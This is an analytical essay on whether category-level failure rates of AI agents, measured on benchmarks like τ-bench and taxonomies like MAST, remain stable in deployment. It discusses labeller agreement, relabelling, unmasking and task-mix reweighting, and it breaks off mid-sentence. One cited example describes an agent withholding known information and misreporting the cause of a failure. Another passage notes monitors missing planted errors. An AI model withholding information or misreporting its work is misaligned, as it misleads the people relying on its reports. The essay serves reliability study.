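# Whether failure rates measured by category stay stable for AI agents in deployment

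## What a failure profile is and what it assumes

A failure profile lists the ways an AI agent fails and how often each occurs. An agent here is a language model that completes a task in several steps, using tools and choosing each action based on earlier results. Developers read the records of failed runs, sort the failures into categories such as planning errors or wrong tool calls, and count how many fall into each. They use the counts to predict how the agent will fail in real use and to choose what to fix. Both uses assume that failures occur at similar rates outside the test, but the rates could differ for several reasons.

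### From one failed run to a number

A customer wants to remove a garden hose from a pending order and keep everything else. The shop's assistant is an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with tools for looking up, cancelling and modifying orders. At step 33, the agent acts as if it could cancel just one item. The shop's policy does not allow partial cancellations, so the whole order is cancelled and the run counts as a failure.

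The customer was another language model, and the shop is part of τ-bench, a benchmark of retail tasks. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o once on each of 115 such tasks and collected the 39 runs that failed. Annotators then read each run's trajectory, the record of the agent's actions and observations. (The AI developer Anthropic also uses the words "transcript" and "trace" for this record in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026).) The annotators marked every misstep and gave exactly one of nine labels to the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. Annotating each retail run took about 20 minutes. The garden-hose run and five others got the label "Intent-Plan Misalignment", meaning that the agent had misread the goal or its constraints and planned accordingly.

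Barke and colleagues publish only the percentage of failed runs in each category, but they also give the totals, so the counts and rates are easy to work out:

| Failure category | Failed runs | Share of 39 failures | Rate over 115 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-specified user intent | 13 | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| Departure from instructions or plan | 8 | 20.5% | 7.0% |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 8 | 20.5% | 7.0% |
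| Intent-plan misalignment | 6 | 15.4% | 5.2% |
| Intent not supported by any tool | 2 | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Invention of information | 1 | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| System failure | 1 | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| All failures | 39 | 100% | 33.9% |

A category share is the failures of one category divided by all failures. A category rate is the failures of one category divided by all runs, including the ones that went fine. The failure profile is the list of rates, for this one agent on this one set of tasks. (The remaining two categories, invalid tool calls and blocks by guardrails, have no retail runs at all. That is a little odd, because the paper's appendix describes a retail run whose root cause is an invalid tool call, so the counts may be off by a run or so.)

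Because each run gets only one label, the profile leaves out many of the failures the annotators found. They counted 52 failures in the 39 retail runs, and 295 in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents browse the web and handle files. In one retail run, the agent skipped verifying the customer's identity and later miscounted the T-shirts in stock. Barke and colleagues use that run as their example of misinterpreted tool output, so the skipped identity check does not appear in the profile. The rule suits someone who wants to know what made the run fail, but not someone concerned about identity checks.

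A failure profile also describes the model's harness, the software that manages its context, tools and stopping rules. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what a benchmark's harness typically includes, such as system prompts, memory formats, retry policies and termination rules, and treats any score as a joint property of the model, harness and environment. Failure rates also depend on all three. With the same GPT-4o model, a harness that required a second confirmation before cancelling a multi-item order might have caught the garden-hose error.

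### What developers do with a profile

The simplest use of a failure profile is to forecast failures. If 5.2% of retail runs end in a misaligned plan, then 10,000 customer requests should produce about 520 misaligned plans, provided that the requests resemble those in the test. That condition may not hold for the largest category in the table. In the example Barke and colleagues give for it, the instructions never specify which of several black lamps the customer wants, and the annotators put the fault on the customer's side. The rate of such failures in a real shop depends on how real shoppers phrase their requests.

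*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a published distribution of coding-agent failures describes the tasks, systems and permissions of one study, and is not a base rate for other agents. The author ran into this problem when an early list of categories for the project's own agents omitted failures that turned out to dominate their traces.

Developers also use profiles to decide which failures to fix first. Under-specified requests account for 13 of the 115 runs, so a repair that made the agent ask the right question every time could raise the success rate from 66% to at most 77%, more than fixing any other category could. But this maximum assumes that every run saved from this failure would then succeed. The black-lamp run would probably have failed anyway, in a different category. Three steps after the trouble with the lamp, the agent changed the order too early,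 which locked it and prevented the customer from swapping a backpack.

Nobody can read everything an agent does, so people have to choose what to check. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested a scheme that assigns a severity level to each kind of finding and uses fixed rules to decide who reviews it. On 220 runs of a document-auditing system, the rules sent 10,210 findings of marginal severity to automated tracking and 243 critical ones, about 2% of the total, to human investigators. However, the test was synthetic, and the researchers had planted errors of the kind an auditor would most want to find. The monitors missed them, and documents with planted errors looked the same as clean ones. Boston and colleagues attributed this to faults in how the system's stages fitted together, which masked everything else.

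### Where the practice comes from

Sorting failures into kinds, and ranking the kinds, is an old habit in engineering. It goes by the name of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and the US military had a written procedure for it by 1949. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a failure mode as "the manner by which a failure is observed". An engineer goes through a design item by item, lists the modes in which each could fail, works out what each would do to the whole system, and assigns a severity. Where data exist, a further step gives each mode a criticality number:

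C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α is the fraction of its failures that take this form, β is the chance that such a failure leads to the loss in question, and t is the operating time. In the terms used above, α is a category share and α × λ is a category rate.

Agent researchers borrowed the method openly. Boston and colleagues adapt FMEA for their severity rules. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* (April 2025) grew out of an FMEA by the company's AI Red Team, which probes its AI systems for weaknesses.

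The analogy with hardware is looser than the shared name suggests. The Department of Defense states that its standard does not apply to software. The standard's failure rates come from handbooks of electronic parts, with adjustments for stress and environment, and no such handbook exists for planning errors. More importantly, a relay and a resistor are separate objects, and an engineer can usually replace one without altering the other. In an agent, the same model writes the plan and the tool calls, so a change to that model or its instructions can affect both.

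### Rates and shares

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 60 end in a planning failure and 40 in a tool failure. Tool failures then have a rate of 4% of runs and a share of 40% of failures. If the developer halves the planning failures to 30 and nothing else changes, the tool failure rate stays at 4%, but the share rises to 57% (40 of 70 failures). Somebody who saw only the shares could easily conclude that the planning fix had made the agent worse at using tools.

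Shares can also stay the same while failures become more common. If both kinds of failure double, to 120 and 80, the split is still 60 to 40. A category's failure rate is its share of failures multiplied by the overall failure rate. For the garden-hose category, that is 15.4% of 33.9%, or 5.2%. The rate can't be calculated from the share without the overall failure rate or the number of runs behind it.

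This is a practical problem because many papers report only each category's share of all failures. Zhu and colleagues sort the failures of four models and find that reasoning deficits make up 71.6% of those of Qwen3-235B but only 31.8% of those of DeepSeek-V3.2. Parsing failures, where the model's output does not fit the required format, make up another 37.8% of DeepSeek's total. They lower its reasoning share however well it reasons, so the lower share does not by itself show that DeepSeek reasons better. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, likewise measures how common each pattern of behaviour is among failed trajectories.

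Some collections of failures cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) builds its categories from 397 failure records in the research literature and refines them on 1,196 failure episodes from the code-hosting site GitHub. This is a sensible way to find out which failures exist, but calculating a rate would also require the number of runs that succeeded, which the paper does not give.

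Even the engineers' standard uses shares when no failure rates are available. The analyst can then call a mode "frequent" if it contributes more than 0.20 of the item's overall probability of failure, even if the item almost never fails.

### What a rate is made of

Rates are the better number, but a rate is still an average over different kinds of task:

r_k = Σ_x p(x) q_k(x)

The sum runs over task types x, where p(x) is the share of tasks of type x and q_k(x) is the chance that a task of that type ends in failure k. The result, r_k, is the category rate. Together the p(x) make up the task mix.

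Suppose 80% of requests to the shop are address changes, which end in a planning failure 1% of the time, and 20% are partial cancellations, which do so 21% of the time. The overall planning failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%, which is much higher than the risk most customers face and much lower than the risk for the few others. A developer can recompute the rate for a new task mix from the measured q_k(x) for each request type, but not from the 5% alone.

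The 21% is itself an average, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mean success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. If the agent fails predictably, about a fifth of partial cancellations go wrong every time, and a developer can find them and route them to a person. If it fails at random, any partial cancellation might go wrong on any attempt. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure repeated runs of the same task separately from reworded versions of it.

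### The assumptions

To use a profile for forecasts and repairs, a developer must first assume that the categories are separable. Each failure must belong in one category, and labellers (the people or models that assign the categories) must agree on which. That assumption is already a little doubtful for the garden-hose run, where the plan was wrong because it broke the shop's policy. Another labeller might have filed that failure as a departure from instructions. Researchers also define categories differently. Barke and colleagues label the cause from which a run never recovered, while *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups failures by whether they appear in the trajectory's reasoning, control flow or actions. If labellers cannot agree, q_k(x) depends partly on who assigned the categories.

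Forecasting also requires q_k(x) to be stable. The chance that a partial cancellation ends in a planning failure has to stay roughly the same over time, when customers word the request differently, and when the developer installs a new model or harness. The list of categories has to stay the same too. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven new categories to the company's list after about a year.

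Ranking repairs one by one also requires them to be independent, so that lowering q_k(x) for one category leaves it unchanged for all the others. Practitioners do not seem to consider this a safe assumption. Anthropic describes teams that catch problems only in production, "where fixing one failure creates others".

Displacement is a rise in one category's failure rate after a repair aimed at another category. It can happen in several ways. In relabelling, the agent makes the same mistakes as before, but the labeller puts some of them in a different category. In unmasking, the repaired failure had been ending runs before a second failure could appear. The repair can also cause new failures as a side effect. For example, an agent told to confirm every cancellation may ask so many questions that it runs out of steps.

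These call for different responses. Relabelling needs a better labeller and no change to the agent. A side effect can break runs that used to succeed, which may justify undoing the repair. Unmasking affects only runs that were going to fail anyway, but the new failure can be worse than the old one. When Zhu and colleagues moved a safety benchmark to their own harness, the proportion of Llama-3.1-70B's interactions that a scorer judged safe fell from 31.2% to 21.0%. Their reading of the runs suggests that the tidier tool interface let the model complete more actions, including unsafe ones that garbled tool calls had previously stopped.

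## Whether failures can be sorted into separate categories

To test whether failure categories can be separated, researchers often measure how well labellers agree. They have done much less to find out whether the failures in a category share a cause, which matters to anyone who hopes to remove them with one fix.

### How researchers make a taxonomy

A taxonomy of failures is a list of categories, each with a written definition. Several later papers use the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). MAST covers systems, such as a simulated software company, in which several agents with different roles share a task.

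Cemri and colleagues started without a list of categories. Annotators read more than 150 trajectories from five systems, noted what went wrong, and compared each new note with earlier ones until further reading turned up nothing new. Each annotator spent over 20 hours on this. They then grouped the notes into MAST's 14 failure modes under three headings: specification issues (such as repeating steps or not noticing that the task is finished), misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. In one case of misalignment, a supervising agent tells a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent has documentation showing that the app requires a phone number, but it reports only that the credentials are wrong, and the logins keep failing. Cemri and colleagues call this "information withholding".

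Three annotators applied the first draft of the definitions to the same five trajectories and reached a kappa of only 0.24, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They then rewrote, merged, split and deleted failure modes until they agreed on all five. Kappa was 0.92 on five new trajectories and 0.84 on five more. The published figure of 0.88 seems to be the average of those two rounds, so it is based on ten trajectories labeled by three people who had just negotiated the definitions with one another. The 0.79 that annotators reached on two systems held back from the earlier work is probably more informative, because nobody adjusted the taxonomy to fit those systems.

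A taxonomy also depends on what its makers count as a failure. Cemri and colleagues deliberately left inefficiency out of MAST, so it has no label for a run in which two agents spent ten rounds of conversation fetching ten songs from a playlist one at a time, when a single call would have fetched them all. A developer who pays for every call might want such a label.

The trajectories average over 15,000 lines of text, which is too long for people to label thousands of them. Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some worked examples to OpenAI's o1 model and compared its labels with those the annotators had agreed on in the last round. Kappa was 0.77, against 0.58 without the examples. Accuracy was 94%, but o1 missed about 23% of the failures the annotators had marked. If the test covered all five trajectories and all 14 modes, it involved 70 yes-or-no decisions. The model then labelled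 the rest of the collection, which had grown to 1,642 trajectories by the October 2025 revision.

### What kappa measures

Two labellers who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, whether or not they understand the category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of items on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the proportion on which we would expect them to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before.

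*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that trace faults in large software systems, has figures that show how much the correction can matter. Two reviewers each accepted or rejected 500 diagrams of how a fault had spread, and agreed on 97.4% of them. But one reviewer accepted 96.8% of the diagrams and the other 96.6%, so luck alone would have produced agreement on

0.968 × 0.966 + 0.032 × 0.034 = 93.6%

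Kappa is therefore (97.4 − 93.6) / (100 − 93.6), or about 0.59. For the labels naming the agents' failure modes, the reviewers agreed 97.2% of the time and kappa was 0.53. The reviewers were also judging labels that someone else had written, which is easier than choosing a label from scratch.

Because of this correction, a low kappa can mean either that a category is vague or that it is rare. Looking at the kind of decision the labeller has to make helps distinguish the two. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two language models labelled the same 360 runs. They agreed on 93–97% of labels for events such as a robot never sharing what it knew. For "wrong reasoning" they agreed on 80%, and kappa was only 0.17. A labeller can check a trajectory to see whether a message was sent, but deciding whether an agent combined its evidence badly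 requires an opinion about how it should have reasoned. *MAESTRO* (2026) also reports that model judges given the same answer and definitions may disagree about the type of failure.

People have similar trouble. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. They agreed well on which type of node in the system had failed, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two labellers) of 0.81, but kappa was only 0.37 for one of the four failure categories. A single kappa for a whole taxonomy can hide low agreement on one category, so a developer who plans to act on a category needs the kappa for that category.

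Published labels can look more certain than the labelling was. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators first worked independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), was 0.72 on which agent had caused a failure and 0.64 on which step had. They then discussed their differences until they agreed on every label. The discussion probably removed some careless mistakes, but a new annotator who had not taken part could easily repeat the original disagreements.

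According to *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), when a person and a model disagree on a label, the cause may be the model or its prompt rather than the category, and only a second person can settle which. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, the study of published and GitHub failures, had a second person label a sample without seeing the earlier labels, because its main agreement figures, 0.72 and 0.81, compare a person with a model.

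### How labelling errors change the rates

Suppose an agent's true failure rates are 6% for planning and 4% for tool use. The labeller files 20% of the planning failures under tools and 10% of the tool failures under planning. The developer then sees:

Planning: 0.8 × 6% + 0.1 × 4% = 5.2%

Tools: 0.2 × 6% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8%

This labeller labels 84 of every 100 failures correctly, a kappa of 0.68 against the true labels, so it is not especially bad.

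Now suppose the developer repairs the planning, and the true planning rate falls to 2%. The observed tool rate becomes 0.2 × 2% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.0%. Tool failures seem to have dropped by a sixth, although the agent uses its tools as it did before. The repair also looks less effective than it was, because the observed planning rate falls by 3.2 points (from 5.2% to 2.0%), while the true rate falls by 4 points.

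With more categories the same thing happens on a larger scale. If m_jk is the chance that the labeller files a failure of true category k under category j, the observed rate is

r̂_j = Σ_k m_jk r_k

Every category's observed failure rate combines its own true rate with those of any categories the labeller confuses with it. Fixing failures in one category will therefore also change the observed rates of the categories it is confused with.

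After the repair, both observed rates are exactly right, because in 1,000 runs the labeller misfiles four planning failures and four tool failures, and the mistakes cancel out. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* points out that two raters can disagree about individual items and still report similar rates, so low agreement does not make a profile worthless. But the cancellation depends on how common each failure is, and a repair changes that. In the example, the observed rates are wrong before the repair and right after it, so the measured change is wrong.

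Switching to another labelling model can change the measured failure rates even when the agent stays the same. For example, if the new model labels 30% of planning failures as tool failures, the observed tool failure rate rises from 4.8% to 5.4%. This is the relabelling described earlier, and a developer who had also changed the agent that week might well attribute the rise to that change.

A developer who knows the labeller's error rates can undo the blending. In the first case, the true planning rate is

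(0.9 × 5.2% − 0.1 × 4.8%) / (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 4.2% / 0.7 = 6%

Correcting the observed category rates for labelling mistakes requires the labeller's error rates, which have to be estimated from failures whose correct labels are known. It is not clear that anyone has such failures for a category like "wrong reasoning". The correction also becomes unstable as the labeller gets worse. With two categories, if the labeller puts half of each category's failures in the other, the correction divides by zero and the observed rates contain no information about the true split.

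### Failures with several labels

Barke and colleagues gave each failed run one label. Under MAST, a labeller can mark every failure mode that appears in a run. In the October 2025 revision of the MAST paper, Cemri and colleagues show sets of 100 runs with between 162 and 264 labels per set.

When some failed runs contain more than one category of error, the category rates add up to more than the overall failure rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail, and 60 of these contain a planning error, 55 a tool error, and 15 both. The category rates are 6.0% and 5.5%, which add up to 11.5%, but only 10% of runs failed. A repair that removed only the tool errors would prevent at most 40 failures, because the 15 runs with both errors would still have their planning errors. A developer who ranked repairs by these rates would overestimate the benefit of this one by more than a third.

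Shares also become harder to compare. Planning errors start as 60 of 115 labels, or 52%. Suppose a weaker repair removes tool errors only from the 15 runs that had both kinds of error. Those runs all still fail, and planning errors are as common as before, but their share of labels rises to 60%.

MAST's own percentages are shares of this kind. In the April 2025 version the 14 figures add up to 100%, so the 17.14% for step repetition is a share of labels and says nothing direct about how many runs repeat a step. The shares have also changed between revisions:

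| Where the figures appear | Specification | Misalignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A workflow diagram in the April 2025 version | 37.2% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| The main results of the April 2025 version | 41.8% | 36.9% | 21.3% |
| The October 2025 revision | 44.2% | 32.3% | 23.5% |

The diagram's figures seem to come from an earlier draft. The collection grew from just over 200 trajectories in April to 1,642 in October, so the later change in shares could come from different systems and tasks, even if no agent improved or got worse. Other writers quote different sets of figures. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) uses the current shares, while *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) gives the April ones more than a year after they appeared.

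A labeller can also record both kinds of label. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, each failed run gets every MAST mode that applies and one primary mode. The counts of primary labels sum to the number of labelled runs, and the other labels show which errors might remain once the primary one is fixed. The study reports exact agreement on the primary label in 87.5% of cases. It excludes failed runs without a usable record from the MAST percentages. This would distort the percentages if some kinds of failure tend to destroy the record.

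When each run has only one label, *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* recommends checking how many runs could have had several, because that number limits what the distribution of single labels can show. If the labeller tries the categories in a fixed order and stops at the first that fits, the paper also recommends labelling the runs again with the order reversed. If the distribution changes a lot, much of its shape came from the order of the categories.

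Multiple labels at least make it possible to see which failures occur together. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.32 between MAST's three headings, which they took as a sign that the headings capture different things. The correlation between individual failure modes reached 0.63, and they warn that an automated labeller might conflate modes with similar symptoms. A correlation like that could also arise because one mistake leads to the other, or because both come from the same weakness. The labels alone don't show which explanation is right, and each would call for a different fix.

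### Whether one category holds one kind of failure

Two labellers may agree perfectly on which tasks an agent left incomplete, even if the agent had a different reason each time. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), Huang, Ma and colleagues tried to identify the reasons by testing possible explanations on new tasks.

Huang and colleagues started from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks. A language model turned these into new tasks, each with a program to check the result, and another session of the same model looked for flaws. When an agent failed, a model read the trajectory and explained what the agent did wrong, at what point, which feature of the task triggered the error, and what the agent should have done. They collected 1,244 explained failures from 22 combinations of model and harness.

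Huang and colleagues group failures with software that scores how similar their explanations are and links pairs that seem to describe the same error, using a model to check the doubtful pairs. They compared the resulting groups with eight fixed categories on a set of 961 failures. The largest category, "incomplete", held 264 failures, which were spread across 163 groups. Some agents in this category planned the call they needed but never issued it, while others kept researching until the run ended and never created the file. A time limit on research might help the agents that kept researching, but it would not help those that had already planned their call.

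The 163 groups may not correspond to 163 separate causes. They average 1.6 incomplete failures each, and across all 961 failures, 381 of the 505 groups contained only one. A failure in a group by itself may have its own cause, or the software may be dividing failures too finely.

The same failures can be sorted into a few very broad categories or several hundred narrow ones, depending heavily on one grouping rule. If failure A resembles B, and B resembles C, the links put A and C together even when they have little in common, and long chains of links can pull most of the collection into one group. To prevent this, the rule requires the average similarity inside a group to exceed the similarity between any member and any outsider by a set margin. With a margin of 0.05, Huang and colleagues sorted 961 failures into 505 groups. Without the rule, they got 23 groups, one of which held 650 failures.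 With a margin of 0.20, they got 665 groups, only 38 of which had more than one member.

Huang and colleagues have evidence for the setting they chose. They set some failures aside, wrote descriptions of the groups from the rest, and had a model use those descriptions to sort the held-back failures. A pairwise check confirmed 91.8% of the assignments with the rule and 78.0% without it. These figures exclude failures that matched no description, and the same model did the sorting and the checking, so it may have repeated its own errors. But two people also checked 30 failures, each paired once with its assigned description and once with a similar wrong one. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of the wrong ones. The descriptions seem to fit the failures fairly well, even if the number of groups is partly a subjective choice.

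A description can fit a failure and still give the wrong cause, so Huang and colleagues built "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the context. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the required report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the answer in another format. Huang and colleagues counted an error as recurring behaviour if it appeared in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with at least three tested.

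| Result for 119 explanations | Number |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| It met the criterion for recurring behaviour | 20 |
| It recurred, but in too few siblings | 26 |
| Fewer than three siblings were available | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half predicted no recurrences and about a fifth met the criterion. This is a poor record for explanations that had seemed reasonable, and most taxonomies rest on explanations that nobody has tested this way.

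Some of the 48 may still be right. The search normally gave an agent three attempts at each task, so three siblings allow nine attempts. If an error has an independent 10% chance of occurring on each attempt, there is a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that it appears in none of the nine. The model may also have identified the right error but the wrong trigger, in which case the siblings tested the wrong thing.

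Most pairs of agents also shared no groups. Huang and colleagues found that four of the nine pairs that differed only in model version or harness (44%) had at least one group in common, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs (14%). Related agents seem to share more of their specific errors, but five of the nine related pairs shared no group. The comparison is rough because the same agents appear in several pairs. One harness also timed out on 46% of its runs, compared with 12–13% for the others. When Huang and colleagues counted only completed runs, one of the four pairs lost its only shared group.

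None of these counts can serve as failure rates, because the search adapts to what it finds. When a new failure appears, the software builds siblings designed to reproduce it, so an agent that gets a longer or more fruitful search will have more recorded failures. GLM-5 had failures in 35 groups and its successor GLM-5.2 in 6, but on a small fixed set of tasks, with 18 attempts each, the difference between the two could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.45).

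Some of the failures may not have been the agents' fault. Huang and colleagues checked 20 of the generated tasks by hand and found that six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous rule about output format. An explanation of why the agent failed such a task could be clear and still describe an error the agent never made.

### Whether similar names mean separate causes

The best reason to trust the usual categories is that different teams keep finding them. Albayaydh and colleagues collected more than sixty named types of error from 27 papers and merged them into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and problems with measurement. They observe that several of the teams had arrived at similar categories using unrelated annotators. For example, two taxonomies of tool errors, one with seven categories and one with four, overlap substantially.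 Albayaydh and colleagues consider this better evidence than agreement within any single team.

Two teams singled out calls with missing or incorrect arguments, which they would have had no reason to do if the categories were arbitrary. But some of the matches are loose. Albayaydh and colleagues match MAST's three headings to their own clusters for coordination and measurement. Their measurement cluster covers faulty benchmarks, such as tests whose solutions had leaked, whereas MAST's verification heading covers agents that don't check their own work properly. A developer would repair the test in the first case and the agent in the second. Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

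The teams are also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Zhu and colleagues built their failure taxonomy partly from the categories of earlier benchmarks, and *Ask Your Advisor* adopts MAST in full. When later papers take their category names from earlier ones, their agreement adds little evidence for those categories.

Attempts to match categories one by one work less well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private, and it compares its failure modes with MAST's. The match is approximate, and several of the new modes correspond to a single MAST mode. Some new modes, such as a useful capability that the other agents never discover, have no equivalent in MAST. Three MAST modes, including the loss of conversation history, have no equivalent on the new list because they require a process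 that all the agents share. The categories depend on the system's design at least as much as on any general weakness of language models.

Even if labellers agreed perfectly on what to call each failure, its cause could remain unclear. Most agents make plans, call tools, read the results and decide when to stop, so people who read trajectories will naturally sort errors by these stages. But a single weakness can cause errors at several stages. An agent that loses track of a long conversation might repeat a step, ignore a message, or stop before checking its work, and these errors would fall into different MAST categories. The same symptom can also have several causes. Cemri and colleagues note that information can go missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the conversation had grown too long. They hope that finer modes will separate such cases, but the labeller still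 has to infer the cause from the trajectory.

Merging categories makes the problem worse. Albayaydh and colleagues put invented function names and incorrect numbers of function calls in one category, treating both as failures to identify the right tool. A check against the list of available functions would catch every invented name but miss an agent that calls a real function four times when one call is enough.

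A category based on symptoms may be enough for a forecast. A shop that wants to know how many orders will be left unfinished needs a label that people apply consistently, and it can ignore the causes as long as the tasks and the agent stay the same. A developer choosing a repair also needs to know the causes. If "incomplete" accounts for 27% of an agent's failures, a developer who adds a reminder to save the file can expect to fix only the runs that failed because the agent skipped that step, and the category's rate doesn't show how many there are.

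## How the mix and length of tasks change the profile

An agent's failure profile can change with the mix of tasks, even when the agent handles each kind of task as before. Suppose short tasks end in a planning failure 1% of the time and a tool failure 4% of the time, while for long tasks the rates are 12% and 5%. When 90% of tasks are short, the overall planning failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%, and the tool failure rate is 4.1%. When only half are short, the rates are 6.5% and 4.5%. Planning failures become more common than tool failures once long tasks exceed 30% of the total, so a developer who always repairs the most common failure would then switch from tools to planning.

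### Separating the tasks from the agent

A category rate averages the failure chances of different task types, so it can change because the task mix p(x) changes or because the chances q_k(x) do. The change between two periods splits exactly into two parts:

Δr_k = Σ_x Δp(x) · q̄_k(x) + Σ_x p̄(x) · Δq_k(x)

Here Δ means the later value minus the earlier one, and a bar means the average of the two. The first sum is the task-mix part, and the second is the within-type part. In the example, the share of short tasks falls by 0.4 and that of long tasks rises by the same amount. The task-mix part for planning is −0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 12% = 4.4 points, which is the whole rise from 2.1% to 6.5%, so the within-type part is zero. For tools, the task-mix part is −0.4 × 4% + 0.4 × 5% = 0.4 points, again the whole change.

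Now suppose the developer also improves planning over the same period, so that only 8% of long tasks end in a planning failure. The overall rate is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.5%, more than twice the original 2.1%, so planning appears to have got worse. The task-mix part of the change is −0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = +3.6 points, because the tasks got harder, and the within-type part is 0.3 × (−4%) = −1.2 points, because the agent got better at planning.

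The total is exact, but the size of each part depends on which task mix is chosen as the weight. The repair lowers the failure rate by 0.4 points under the old mix and 2.0 points under the new one, and the formula averages these two figures. A developer who wants to know how much the repair helps today should probably use today's mix.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers call the task mix an operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined it as a quantitative description of how people will use a system, and proposed dividing development effort among functions according to their use. Course slides by Musa (1999) give the example of a telephone service. Answered voice calls from customers without a pager make up 18% of its operations, unanswered ones 17%, and faxes 15%.

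How a program is used affects how often it fails, because it can contain many faults that users rarely encounter. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the 0.2 prevented by removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

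Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults, which deliberately favours difficult cases, from testing to estimate how often a system will fail in use. Benchmarks of difficult tasks are closer to the first kind. Their failure profiles can help developers find things to repair, but the most common failure on a benchmark may be rare among customers.

Even with ordinary questions, the mix can greatly change a model's overall accuracy. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resembled the easier set, the model would answer about 84% correctly. With the opposite mix, it would answer about 62% correctly.

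### Reweighting a test to a new task mix

A developer can weight each test run by its task type's share of the new tasks divided by that type's share of the test. This gives the same forecast as putting the new task mix into the rate formula.

Suppose the test has 900 short tasks and 100 long ones, with 9 planning failures among the short tasks and 12 among the long ones. For an even mix of short and long tasks, each short task gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each long task a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted number of planning failures is 9 × 0.56 + 12 × 5 = 65, which is 6.5% of 1,000 tasks, as before.

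The forecast now depends heavily on the 100 long runs. Twelve planning failures in those runs are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 20%, so the planning forecast could reasonably be between 4% and 10%, compared with 4.5% for tools. Even a test of 1,000 runs therefore leaves some doubt about which category will have the highest failure rate. If the test had included no long tasks, weighting could not have supplied the missing information.

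Reweighting also works for a test that deliberately favours failure-prone cases, but Zhao notes that the developer must know how much more often each kind of case appears in the test than in ordinary use. A set of tasks collected because they looked difficult usually lacks that information.

The new task mix may be uncertain too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, estimate it from a log of requests. If m of M logged requests belong to a type, they put its expected share between

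m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s sets how much weight to give to beliefs held before seeing the log. With s = 2 and a log of only 20 requests, 10 of them long, the share of long tasks lies between 45% and 55%. In the running example this puts planning failures between 6% and 7%, a much narrower range than the one that comes from having tested so few long tasks. Tunctürk and colleagues found something similar in their own system, where uncertainty about the agents contributed more than uncertainty about use. They had only assumed a range for the task mix, however, and had no log to estimate it from.

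### When task types are too coarse

Reweighting assumes that the mix of tasks within each type stays the same. If "long tasks" include both long conversations and requests about several orders, and the second group's share grows, the 12% failure rate for long tasks will change even if the overall proportion of long tasks doesn't.

Researchers in medical imaging call a related problem hidden stratification. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a classifier that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It did much better on patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, than on patients without one. Because both groups had the same label, the overall score hid the weaker performance on untreated patients, the ones doctors most needed to find.

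Suppose a classifier detects 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 60% of those without, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set have drains. It detects 88% overall. A hospital could correct for how common collapsed lungs are among its own patients and still expect the classifier to detect 88% of them, but in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it would detect 60%.

Tunctürk and colleagues ask for task types whose tasks are all about equally difficult, but their own experiment shows that this is hard. They had models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. They sorted the substances into two types, those with one hazard statement and those with several. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed none of its 20 runs on substances with one statement and 30 of its 70 runs (43%) on substances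 with several.

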